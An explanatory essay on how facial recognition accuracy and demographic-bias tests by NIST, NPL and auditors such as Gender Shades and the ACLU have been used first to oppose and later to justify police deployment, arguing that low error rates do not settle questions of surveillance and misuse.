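# How accuracy and bias evaluations can legitimize the deployment of dangerous AI

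## What facial recognition tests measure and what they leave out

Accuracy and bias evaluations measure how often an AI system makes mistakes and whether it makes more of them for some groups of people than for others. Governments, police forces and companies consider the results when deciding whether to deploy a system. Facial recognition software, which compares images of faces to establish or check who someone is, has been tested this way for years. Critics first cited its high and unequal error rates as a reason to keep police from using it. As error rates fell, supporters began to cite the same kind of test as a reason to deploy it.

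A system with few errors can still be dangerous because it can do serious harm when it works as intended or when someone misuses it. How much an accuracy test reveals about that danger depends on what the testers count. Two public laboratories, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), do much of this testing.

### From a photograph to a match

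The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, describes the three parts of a face recognition algorithm. A detector finds the face in an image, then crops and shrinks it, often to a square between 112 and 256 pixels wide, which is too coarse to show skin pores or single hairs. A neural network converts the pixels into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator then computes a similarity score from two templates, a single number that is high if the two faces are much alike.

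Most of the difficulty is in making the template. The network has to produce similar templates from photographs of the same person, even when the lighting, expression, angle and person's age differ, and dissimilar templates for two people who look alike. Developers train it on varied images of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people, but they rarely have images from the place where a customer will use the software.

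Unlike a correctly typed password, two photographs of a face never match exactly, so somebody has to choose a threshold, the similarity score above which the system reports a match. Different algorithms have no common scale for these scores. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's benchmarks, Grother (2026) gave the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm scored the pair at 6803.72 and another at 0.4118, and both scores were strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 failed to match the pair, with a score of 0.562. A score also cannot be read as the probability that two photographs show the same person, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025). The threshold is a policy choice that belongs to the system's owner, and tests can only inform it by measuring the consequences of each option.

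Public debate often confuses three tasks that software performs on faces. One of them, gender classification, assigns a face to a category without comparing it to other faces. The National Academies excluded classification by race, gender or age from their study because they did not consider it facial recognition. A high error rate in gender classification is not direct evidence that a police search will identify the wrong person, although uneven training data could cause both errors.

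Verification (1:1) checks whether two photos show the same person, as at a passport gate. Identification (1:N) searches for one face in a database of many people. Police mostly use identification, either live or retrospectively. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera, in real time, with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Retrospective facial recognition compares a stored image, such as a CCTV still, with a photo database after the event.

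### Error rates and the threshold

Verification can go wrong in two ways. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between photos of two different people that score at or above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that score below it. At a passport gate, a false match lets an impostor through and a false non-match sends a genuine traveller to a staffed desk.

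Identification has its own pair of measures. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is how often a search for someone who is not in the database or watchlist returns a match. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is how often a search for someone who is in it correctly finds them. In live use, each person who walks past the camera counts as one search.

A longer list gives more chances of a false match. If a search consists of N independent comparisons, then

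FPIR = 1 − (1 − false match rate)^N,

which is close to N times the false match rate as long as the result is small. A false match rate of one in a million, excellent at a passport gate, becomes an FPIR of about 1% against a list of 10,000 faces. Some identification algorithms do not work as a series of separate comparisons, so NIST's *FRTE Demographics* calls for separate tests of those.

Raising the threshold lowers both FPIR and TPIR, because the same bar applies to wrong matches and right ones. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) gives these results for one product, with a watchlist of about 180,000 images:

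| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 48 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 21 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 7 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 2 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0.00% | 0 |

The percentages come from just under 4,000 walks past the cameras by 401 people, and only three of those people triggered the seven false alerts at a threshold of 55. The zero in the last row therefore means that false alerts were too rare to see in this test. NPL divides the FPIR by ten for a watchlist a tenth as long, which gives about one false alert per 5,700 passers-by at a threshold of 55.

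Police do not always prefer more accurate systems. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British forces had complained about a more accurate version of a search system because it produced fewer potential suspects.

Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people's faces in a city centre, and 50 of those people are on the watchlist. At a TPIR of 80%, the system finds 40 of them and misses 10. At an FPIR of 0.1%, it also produces false alerts for about 100 of the other 99,950 people, so fewer than three in ten of the roughly 140 alerts are correct. If the FPIR is 0.01%, there are only about 10 false alerts, and four in five alerts are correct.

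The higher of those two rates is realistic. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests in its guidance that FPIR should stay below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. A system at that limit would still produce mostly false alerts in this example. The proportion of false alerts also depends on how many wanted people walk past. With 5 in the crowd instead of 50, there would be 4 correct alerts and still about 100 false ones. Cutting FPIR tenfold while keeping TPIR at 80% requires better software or better images, because raising the threshold on the same system would normally lose some of the 40 correct alerts.

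The fall from 0.1% to 0.01% makes the system more useful to whoever runs it, whether the 50 people are wanted for robbery or are the organisers of a lawful protest.

Error rates also differ between groups defined by race, sex or age. NIST calls these differences "demographic differentials" rather than "bias", which has too many meanings. They arise because a system normally applies one fixed threshold to everybody, while one group's scores may run higher than another's. Failures to recognise someone depend heavily on the photograph. Dark skin may be poorly lit, for example, or the camera may be at the wrong height for a very tall person. False matches between different people occur even with pristine photographs, and one cause is a training set with too few faces from the affected group.

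In one of NIST's illustrations, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for East Asian women was about 200 times that for eastern European women. The database held more than three times as many East Asian women as eastern European women, which raises their chance of a false match, but that accounts for only a small part of a 200-fold gap. NIST published a report on such demographic effects in 2019. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) describes them as persistent in NIST's latest verification results.

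### Who runs the tests, and on what images

NIST tests algorithms, which developers anywhere can submit for free, on images it keeps private. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reported identification results on 26.6 million reasonably well controlled photographs of 12.3 million people and on three smaller sets of less constrained pictures. For its demographic comparisons in identification, NIST searches visa-style application photographs against pictures from border crossings. Because it has no detailed records of ethnicity, it uses country of birth as a stand-in.

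Headline accuracy figures depend heavily on the quality of the photographs. The leading algorithms of 2023 returned the right entry in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million mugshots. The National Academies warn that the subjects cooperated and the photography followed a standard, and that accuracy "falls off sharply" without those conditions. Grother similarly says that, as of 2026, face search will always succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photo is not too old, and nobody has manipulated the image or taken it under bad conditions. Even this claim has caveats about twins, demographics and the details of the application.

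The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tests particular products for particular police uses. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) evaluated the NEC software that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were then using. In July and August 2022, 401 volunteers (police cadets under 18, and actors and extras hired through agencies) walked repeatedly past the cameras at five live deployments in London and Cardiff. NPL later replayed the footage against a watchlist that combined the volunteers' photographs with about 180,000 custody images. The volunteers were not on the operational watchlists, and the results exclude the roughly 130,000 members of the public who passed the same cameras. NPL has since used the same material to test other products, including the search software of the Police National Database, the national store of custody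 photographs (National Physical Laboratory, 2025).

This is street footage, so it is closer to police work than most of NIST's portraits are. Mansfield reported a true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 100% for retrospective searches, but those searches had no similarity threshold. Without one, the software returns the closest faces it can find whether or not the person is in the database, and human examiners have to sort through them. The 100% TPIR therefore doesn't show what happens when the person is not in the database.

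The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) did apply a threshold, which makes its result stronger. Within a certain range of settings, the software found everyone it should have and made no false matches. The 3,513 searches for people in the database used custody-style photographs, phone and camera pictures, and selfies, mostly well posed and all in focus. None of these images was a CCTV still, although retrospective searches often start with one.

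### Three questions about a system

Whether a facial recognition system works is a separate question from what it makes possible and from whether a particular organization should use it for a particular purpose. A person can believe without contradiction that the system works and that the organization should not use it for that purpose.

A reliability evaluation tests whether a system does its intended task correctly and equally well for different groups. The NIST and NPL error rates above come from this type of evaluation. NPL's evaluation is even narrower, since it assesses only the algorithm's outcomes, not what an officer does with an alert.

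A capability evaluation tests what a system can do, including things its developer did not intend. Grother's talk included something close to one. Ten algorithms used a 2014 photograph of Grother in full profile to search a database that held a 2004 portrait of him among 12 million other people, and the portrait came back as the top match. This is an impressive reliability result, but it also means that someone with the right database could identify a stranger who never faced the camera. A misuse assessment follows up on such a capability by examining who could use it to do harm, how, and how much more effectively than by other means.

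Test results are only one part of the judgement about whether a given body should use the system. The National Academies separate concerns about poor performance from concerns about problematic use or misuse, and hold that the two call for different policies. Better software can address poor performance, but problematic use or misuse may require training, legal limits or prohibition, because technology that performs acceptably can still produce bad outcomes for society. Error rates can't settle the questions that the National Academies committee says courts and legislatures will have to consider, which include who uses the technology, where, for what purpose, and whether there is individual suspicion.

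Error rates still matter to the decision. A system that mostly stops the wrong people is a bad idea for almost any purpose, so a failed test can be reason enough to refuse it. Passing the test removes that objection but doesn't address the others. It is also reasonable for a study to have a narrow scope, as long as readers keep it in mind. For instance, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* acknowledges that mass surveillance raises serious concerns and explicitly sets them aside.

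Legitimation occurs when people overlook what a test covered and treat its result as a reason to permit a use it did not examine. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* comes close to this. The force, which has used the technology since August 2024, commissioned studies of its algorithm from the University of Cambridge and NPL. These studies, advice on how to interpret them and its own deployment records reassured the force that the system can run "safely, lawfully and equitably" at some settings. The force also gives reasons unrelated to the tests, such as more than 120 arrests. But error rates bear mainly on whether the system runs "equitably". Whether a deployment is lawful also depends on who is on the watchlist and why, which NPL did not examine.

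Opponents of facial recognition also sometimes combine objections to its errors with objections to its use. When Mansfield's study appeared, Big Brother Watch (2023), a British civil liberties group, objected to race and sex bias in the software and in the same statement called live facial recognition "suspicionless mass surveillance". Better software could reduce the bias, but the objection to surveillance would still apply if the software made no errors.

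The testers are fairly clear about the limits of their work. Grother said in his talk that NIST's benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement decisions. It is unclear why people so often treat a result about whether a system works as an answer to whether a particular organization should use it.

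## How audits made error and bias the main objection

### Police databases without rules

Before researchers published error rates by race and sex, critics of police facial recognition in the United States objected mainly that police used it without rules. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016) reported on a year-long Georgetown University investigation that included more than 100 records requests to police departments. It found that police could search the faces of about half of American adults, over 117 million people. Most were searchable because at least 26 states let police search driving licence and state ID photographs.

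No state had a comprehensive law on police use of face recognition. Of 52 agencies that had used the technology, only one had a policy that expressly barred officers from tracking people engaged in political or religious speech. Nine said they logged and audited searches for misuse, but only one of them supplied documents showing that its audits worked. The study describes how police arrested Chris Wilson, a student, for trespass at a Florida protest in February 2016. Wilson completed a diversion programme that ended the case, but by then the mugshot had probably gone into two face databases. Police could then identify Wilson from a photograph taken at the next protest, and more accurate software would make that easier.

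Errors were a smaller part of the argument. Three of the study's eleven main findings concerned accuracy or race. Garvie and colleagues cited research, co-authored by an FBI expert, suggesting the software was less accurate on Black people. They also noted that no independent body tested for racially biased errors, and two major companies told them they ran no such tests internally. The researchers considered police use inevitable and did not want to stop it. They asked legislatures to require reasonable suspicion before a search and to ban tracking by political or religious belief, and they asked NIST to test regularly for bias. NIST could run such tests without a new law, and it published a large set of results three years later.

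Civil rights groups also focused on bias when they appealed to the federal government. On the day the study appeared, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and others asked the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division to investigate possible racial bias in police use of face recognition, according to Georgetown Law's *Half of All American Adults are in a Police Face Recognition Database* (2016).

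### Gender Shades

The most famous evidence of unequal errors came in February 2018 from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018). *Gender Shades* measured how well three commercial services told women from men, not whether they could recognise anyone.

Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set, released by NIST, and 86.2% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because many of their parliamentarians were women and their populations differ widely in skin colour. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker.

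In April and May 2017 the researchers ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a company based in China. These are the shares of each group that the services misclassified:

| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
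| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits but between 61% and 72% of the errors. The last column, which gives aggregate figures, doesn't show this disparity. Buolamwini and Gebru warned that a company might use such a figure to justify calling a product ready for the market.

Differences in photo quality could have caused the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. To check, the researchers separately analysed the South African portraits, which had the most consistent pose and lighting and included many people of both skin groups. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that set and nobody else. Skin colour may still not be the whole cause. The researchers suggest that it may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.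 They also expected higher error rates on everyday photographs, because official portraits are among the easiest images to classify.

*Gender Shades* said that further work was needed to see whether the same gaps existed in other tasks, including identification and verification. But it also opened with police use of face recognition, and warned that a confident misidentification could lead to a wrongful accusation. *The New York Times* reported the findings under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". A reader could easily conclude that the software police used to find suspects misidentified one in three Black women, but *Gender Shades* contains no evidence for that.

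### What the named companies changed

Buolamwini and Gebru had sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, before publishing them with the companies' names. IBM released a new version of its service 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about 190 days. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then repeated the test in August 2018 on the same portraits and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. For darker-skinned women, the error rates changed as follows:

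| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Every named company's system also became more accurate overall, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so closing the gap did not require sacrificing accuracy for anyone else.

The audit probably caused much of this improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates similar to those of the named companies a year earlier. This comparison is limited because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The test also used a single set of portraits, so a service could have improved more on these faces than on others.

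IBM's own test of its new version put the error rate for darker-skinned women at 3.5%, about a fifth of what the follow-up audit found. IBM counted only answers in which its software reported more than 99% confidence, whereas the auditors counted every answer. Which figure better describes the product in use depends on whether a customer would throw away the uncertain answers, which neither test examined.

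### Amazon and the members of Congress

In July 2018 the ACLU tested face recognition itself. *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes how the group loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, and searched them for every member of the House and Senate. The test cost $12.33. The software matched 28 members with somebody else's arrest photograph.

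The software made 28 false matches in 535 searches, a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 5%. Each search compared one face with 25,000 others, so the software made roughly one false match per 480,000 comparisons. Because the list was so long, even this low rate linked about one legislator in twenty to a stranger's arrest.

Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. With only 28 false matches, chance could account for some of this difference. But if every member had been equally likely to be mismatched, a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than two in a hundred such tests.

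Amazon objected that the ACLU had left Rekognition at its default confidence threshold of 80%. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Wood (2018), who ran machine learning at Amazon's cloud division, defended that setting as suitable for many general purposes but not for police work, for which Wood recommended 99%. An Amazon spokesperson had separately given the figure for police as "at least 95% or higher", according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018). Amazon also reran the test on a larger dataset and reported no misidentifications.

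The objection is partly fair, because a police force that used the 99% setting would see far fewer false matches than the ACLU did. But Amazon sold the product with the 80% setting, and the software let police use it. The ACLU's *Amazon Facial Surveillance Technology Falsely Identifies 28 Members of Congress with Mugshots* (2018) compared its test to how a sheriff's department in Oregon was already searching mugshots. If Amazon gave two different figures for police, a sheriff could reasonably have been unsure which to use.

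Amazon returned to this argument when the follow-up to *Gender Shades* appeared in January 2019. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* accused the researchers of using gender classification as a proxy for face recognition, testing an outdated version and failing to state a threshold. Amazon had compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million other faces and found no false matches at a 99% threshold. It was right that the two tasks differ, but it published no figure for how many correct matches a police force would lose at the higher threshold.

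By this point Amazon and its critics were arguing about how to run the test, but the ACLU had raised broader concerns. Snow wrote that an identification could lead to people losing their freedom or their lives "whether accurate or not", and that face surveillance could deter people from protesting or practising their religion. Amazon could respond to the false matches by disputing the threshold, but no choice of threshold would address these other concerns.

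### NIST's demographic study

Resolving the dispute required a large, independent test of face recognition itself, broken down by group. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) published one that December, in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, drawn from US mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

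They pointed out that much of the public discussion of bias in face recognition relied on two studies of gender classification, neither of which had evaluated a recognition algorithm. Their results showed that recognition also had a serious problem, with false positive rates that often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. On good-quality application photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for eastern Europeans. On US mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also elevated for Black and Asian people. Women had more false positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than the middle-aged.

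A factor of 100 matters most in a search of a long list. At a false match rate of one in a million, a person who is not on a list of 10,000 people has a 1% chance of being falsely matched to someone on it. At one in 10,000, the chance is 63%. These figures assume that everyone on the list belongs to the same group as the person being searched. Real lists are mixed, which would reduce the contrast. Grother and colleagues found that the gaps in one-to-one comparison usually, but not always, carried over to searches.

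Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, reversing part of the pattern. This suggests that developers' choices, probably including which faces they trained on, caused much of the difference.

False negatives, or missed matches, usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three, and they depended more on the camera. In mugshots, which police take with standard equipment, white and Black people had the lowest false negative rates. In border photographs, which are taken more hastily, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. In a police search, a false negative helps a wanted person escape notice, while a false positive can lead police to detain an innocent person.

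The study also contained two results that complicated the case against police use. First, some developers had submitted highly accurate identification algorithms whose false positive differences between groups were too small to detect. Companies selling such software soon cited this in their own favour. Second, when investigators search without a threshold, the software always returns the same number of candidates, so differences in its false positive rate do not affect the output. The examiners who choose among the candidates also make mistakes, and may make more with some groups than with others, but Grother and colleagues did not study human performance.

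NIST thus established that many recognition algorithms made far more false matches for some groups than for others, which *Gender Shades* could not show. Its results also showed that some products were less biased than others, so a police force could answer the charge of bias by buying a better product.

### Why error was an effective objection

Testers could measure error cheaply and repeat the measurement. The ACLU needed $12.33 and a list of legislators to produce one number that fitted in a headline. The harm to free speech that worried Garvie and colleagues is much harder to count, because the people affected decide to stay at home. The choice of subjects also mattered, because the legislators the ACLU wanted to persuade could imagine themselves as the victims. The 28 falsely matched members came from both parties and all parts of the country.

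Unequal error rates also fitted discrimination law. In the United States, disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but burden one group more than another, even if nobody intends it. In 2016 the civil rights coalition had asked officials to examine whether face recognition had a "disparate impact on communities of color", in words quoted by the digital rights group EFF. A difference in error rates between groups is natural evidence for such a claim. Legislatures, by contrast, had written hardly any law on whether police should be able to search everyone's driving licence photograph.

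Companies could also reduce error without giving up their product. IBM could release a better classifier in about two months, but no software update can require a detective to have reasonable suspicion. Reducing error was also good business, because customers prefer software that works on everyone. The fix could create new problems, though. To make its training data more varied, IBM collected photographs of faces from the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

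Despite these advantages, an objection based only on a high error rate no longer holds once the rate falls. The ACLU and Georgetown researchers had raised other objections too, but their numbers were repeated more widely than the rest of their arguments.

### The withdrawals of 2020

On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, IBM told members of Congress that it was leaving the facial recognition business. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) quoted IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, as writing that the company no longer offered "general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". Digital Trends' *IBM will no longer develop or research facial recognition tech* reported that IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology. Within days, Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition, and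 Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until a federal law governed it.

The audits contributed to Amazon's and IBM's changes of policy on facial recognition but do not fully explain them. Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling to police had cited *Gender Shades*. But Amazon had continued to defend police use after two unfavourable tests in 2018 and the NIST study in 2019, and changed course only during nationwide protests against police violence. IBM's stated reasons also went beyond accuracy. In his letter, Krishna opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). The letter also called for bias testing of AI used in law enforcement (Law Society of Ireland, 2020, *IBM pledge to shelve facial-rec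 tech over bias concerns*).

The promises were limited in scope. They bound only three large technology companies, so specialist suppliers could keep selling. One of these was NEC, whose software London's Metropolitan Police was using in 2022. IBM's promise also covered only "general purpose" facial recognition. In 2023 the company took on a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics platform for Britain's Home Office, which was to include face matching for police and immigration officers. IBM maintained that this was consistent with its 2020 commitment.

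Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, but the pause applied to police, not armies. *The Guardian* reported in November 2026 that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to analyse images of Palestinians, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. As Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes, the leaked documents behind the story do not establish what thresholds or human review the military applied, or that Rekognition decided any particular arrest. The military declined to comment, and Amazon said that it had no visibility into what its customers do on its systems. Amazon had said in 2019 that it suspends customers whom it finds using its services irresponsibly or to infringe civil rights, but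 it is unlikely to find them if it cannot see what they are doing.

Microsoft tied its promise to a federal law, and six years later members of Congress were still proposing one. A bill revived in September 2026 would require federal biometric surveillance systems to have explicit authorization from Congress (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*) and would make federal grants to states conditional on matching bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). One of its sponsors, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts, was among the 28 legislators whom Amazon's software matched with a stranger's arrest photograph in 2018. The ACLU filed two more lawsuits in 2026 over wrongful arrests that followed false matches, one in Maryland and one in Florida.

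## How falling error rates became an argument for deployment

### The defence of facial recognition

Within weeks of NIST's demographic study of December 2019, defenders of facial recognition were citing it too. In January 2020, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, argued in *The Critics Were Wrong* that the best algorithms in the study were "neither racist nor sexist". It pointed out that some of the algorithms tested had never left a research lab, so results for the whole field were a poor guide to the products a government would buy. The worst algorithms missed up to 99% of true matches, while seventeen of the most accurate verification algorithms missed at most 0.49% for Black women and 0.85% for white men.

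ITIF also warned that ratios can exaggerate small differences. At one threshold, an algorithm from the company Camvi falsely matched American Indian women 13 times as often as white men, but those false matches occurred in just over one in 10,000 comparisons between different American Indian women.

The Security Industry Association, a trade group, read the data in the same way. Its *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (2020) reported that only four of 116 algorithms tested on US mugshots had false match rates above 1% for any demographic group, and that six suppliers' identification software had no detectable differences in false positives. The association argued that nobody could have reduced bias this far if it were inherent in the technology.

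The Security Industry Association makes this case most fully in *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns*, updated in July 2026. It says many calls to restrict facial recognition rest primarily on the claim that the technology is inaccurate, particularly for women and minorities. It replies that many leading algorithms are over 99.7% accurate overall, and that the top 100 are more than 97.25% accurate even for the least accurately recognized of 50 demographic groups. The association credits such improvements with "driving widespread adoption" by governments, businesses and consumers.

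*The Flawed Claims About Bias in Facial Recognition* (Baker, 2022) made the argument for a wider audience. Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, describes bias as largely an engineering problem with two causes that engineers can fix: training sets with too few minority faces and badly lit photographs. For example, as US border officials improved lighting and other conditions, their system's error rate for women fell from 1.7% in 2017 to 0.2% in 2019.

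Baker compares the remaining gaps to drugs that work better in men than in women. Doctors adjust the dose and the riskiest drugs carry prominent warnings, but nobody bans them as sexist. A police force could similarly require officers to confirm a match visually before acting on it. Baker also thinks the controversy over bias has done harm. IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had withdrawn from some or all of the market, and Chinese and Russian companies took the top six places in a 2019 NIST verification test.

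Together, these authors make roughly the following argument:

1. Facial recognition helps police solve crimes and find missing people, and it makes borders faster and more secure.
2. The main reason to restrict it was that it misidentified people, especially women and members of minorities.
3. That harm was real, but better training data, cameras and algorithms have made errors rare in the best systems and the gaps between groups small.
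4. Policy should follow current evidence about current systems.

Therefore, governments should allow the best systems, with accuracy standards and human review, instead of banning the technology.

This argument is reasonable, and there is evidence for the benefits it assumes. The Federation of American Scientists, which is critical of the technology's biases, reports that facial recognition helped New York's police make 2,878 arrests in the first five years of its use and helped police in New Delhi identify almost 3,000 missing children. A city council that banned facial recognition in 2019 solely because of its error rates should look at the newer figures.

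### Which objections the argument answers

The conclusion follows only if misidentification was the main reason to restrict the technology. Suppose two people oppose police cameras at a demonstration. One fears that officers will stop the wrong person, and a tenfold fall in the false positive identification rate would remove most of that fear. The other fears that the police will learn who attended. More accurate software would make that easier, so the same test result gives this person more reason to object.

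The defenders know about this second kind of objection but do not answer it. ITIF complains that many critics call the technology inaccurate but refuse to say what accuracy would satisfy them, which suggests that they "oppose it for other reasons". This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses bias to argue for a ban they would want anyway. But those other reasons could be good, and ITIF does not discuss them beyond granting that reasonable people may disagree about when to use facial recognition. Baker attributes restrictions in at least five US states to something close to a "moral panic" about bias, without asking whether legislators had other concerns. The Security Industry Association accepts that the technology needs limits and wants people to use it in "bounded, appropriate ways", but its accuracy figures cannot show where those limits should be.

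Writing for the ACLU in 2024, Gerchick and Cagle object to facial recognition because of both its errors and its use for surveillance, as the ACLU had in 2018. They argue that even perfectly accurate software would be dangerous because governments could use it to follow people to a protest or a doctor's appointment. They openly say that no NIST result could satisfy them.

### NIST's results in 2026

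Errors have become rare on good photographs. The Federation of American Scientists reports that error rates in NIST's tests have roughly halved every two years for decades. In March 2026, the best verification algorithm missed about one in 500 true matches between mugshots, at a threshold that allowed one false match per million comparisons. The Security Industry Association, citing NIST data from June 2026, reports that the leading algorithm missed 0.06% of true matches in visa photographs and 0.28% in border photographs. When investigators search 12 million faces without requiring a minimum match score, software from each of the top 100 developers finds the right person at least 99.74% of the time.

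Less prominent products have become accurate too. In March 2026, the trade news site Biometric Update reported that an algorithm ranked 112th among more than 350 on border photographs missed only 1.08% of true matches. In August, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that accuracy gaps were narrowing and that vendors were competing on scale and on profile photographs.

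Vendors use these results in their advertising. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which supplies biometric systems to governments, announced on 13 August that it ranked first in most of NIST's identification scenarios and in the "top tier in fairness" for false positives. It said its customers could therefore be confident that they "comply with the most demanding AI regulations in the world". NIST measured how often the software makes false matches for different groups. But the EU's AI Act, for example, also restricts who may use facial recognition and for what purpose, and a customer can break those rules even if the software makes no mistakes.

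Other advertisements go less far beyond the test results. ROC (2025), a Denver company, promised the same accuracy and reliability "in every scenario", although the scenarios were those in NIST's benchmark. The top rankings also change quickly. Singal (2026) reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose to the top ranks of the identification leaderboard a month after IDEMIA's announcement.

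Public rankings give companies a commercial reason to reduce bias. Paravision's *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind* advertises that in June 2023 the company's software had the lowest false match rate in the world for whichever demographic group it performed worst on. A company would be unlikely to compete on that measure if NIST did not publish it.

Large differences between groups remain, however, mainly in false matches. The Federation of American Scientists examined NIST's data from March 2025 and found that the top-performing algorithm falsely matched West African women over 65 in about one in 50 comparisons, but eastern European men aged 35 to 50 in about one in 15,000. Across the ten best algorithms, false match rates were on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. Some developers had reduced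 these gaps from one version to the next, while others had let them grow.

The gap is hard to see in the Security Industry Association's figure of 97.25% for the worst-served group, which the association identifies as West African women aged 65 to 99. The figure is almost certainly 100% minus a false match rate of 2.75%, because NIST divides only its false match results into 50 groups by age, sex and region. That rate means about one false match in 36 comparisons, at a threshold that gives about one in 33,000 overall.

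At a passport gate, such an algorithm would let through about one in 36 impostors who tried to use the passport of another woman in this group. The risk of a false match would be higher in a watchlist search. If the list included 25 women from the group, another woman from the group who was not on it would have about a 50% chance of a false match, assuming that the software compares her with each face separately and the operator does not raise the threshold. The association's 2020 benchmark of 1% would also be far too high for searching a long list.

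The association also reports that the top 100 algorithms are over 99.5% accurate for Black and white men and women in US mugshots, and that accuracy is usually lowest for white men. These figures measure how often the software recognises the right person when the false match rate is held at about one in a million. They are good evidence that police software does not miss Black suspects more often than white ones. But because the false match rate is fixed, they can't be used to tell whether the software falsely matches more innocent Black people.

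The association's better argument is about the quality of NIST's data. If someone applies for visas under two names, NIST's records list one person as two, and an algorithm that correctly recognises the face appears to make a false match. The association blames this kind of fraud for much of the gap in the 2019 study, and says NIST has since excluded the Somali records, where the problem was worst. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that wrong labels could inflate some differences, and adds that estimates for small groups are noisy. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the federation that racial differences in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5. NIST's ratios may therefore be too high, but a company's private estimate is weaker evidence than a public test.

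A large ratio between two groups' error rates matters less when errors are rare. If software makes one mistake per billion searches for one group and two for another, nobody needs to worry about the ratio. The Federation of American Scientists accepts this for unlocking phones, but thinks it is too early to say the same of criminal investigations, where photographs are worse and errors more frequent. It also points out that more accurate software may attract more users and so produce more errors in total. For example, if the error rate falls tenfold and police run twenty times as many searches, the number of errors doubles.

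### From the benchmark to the street

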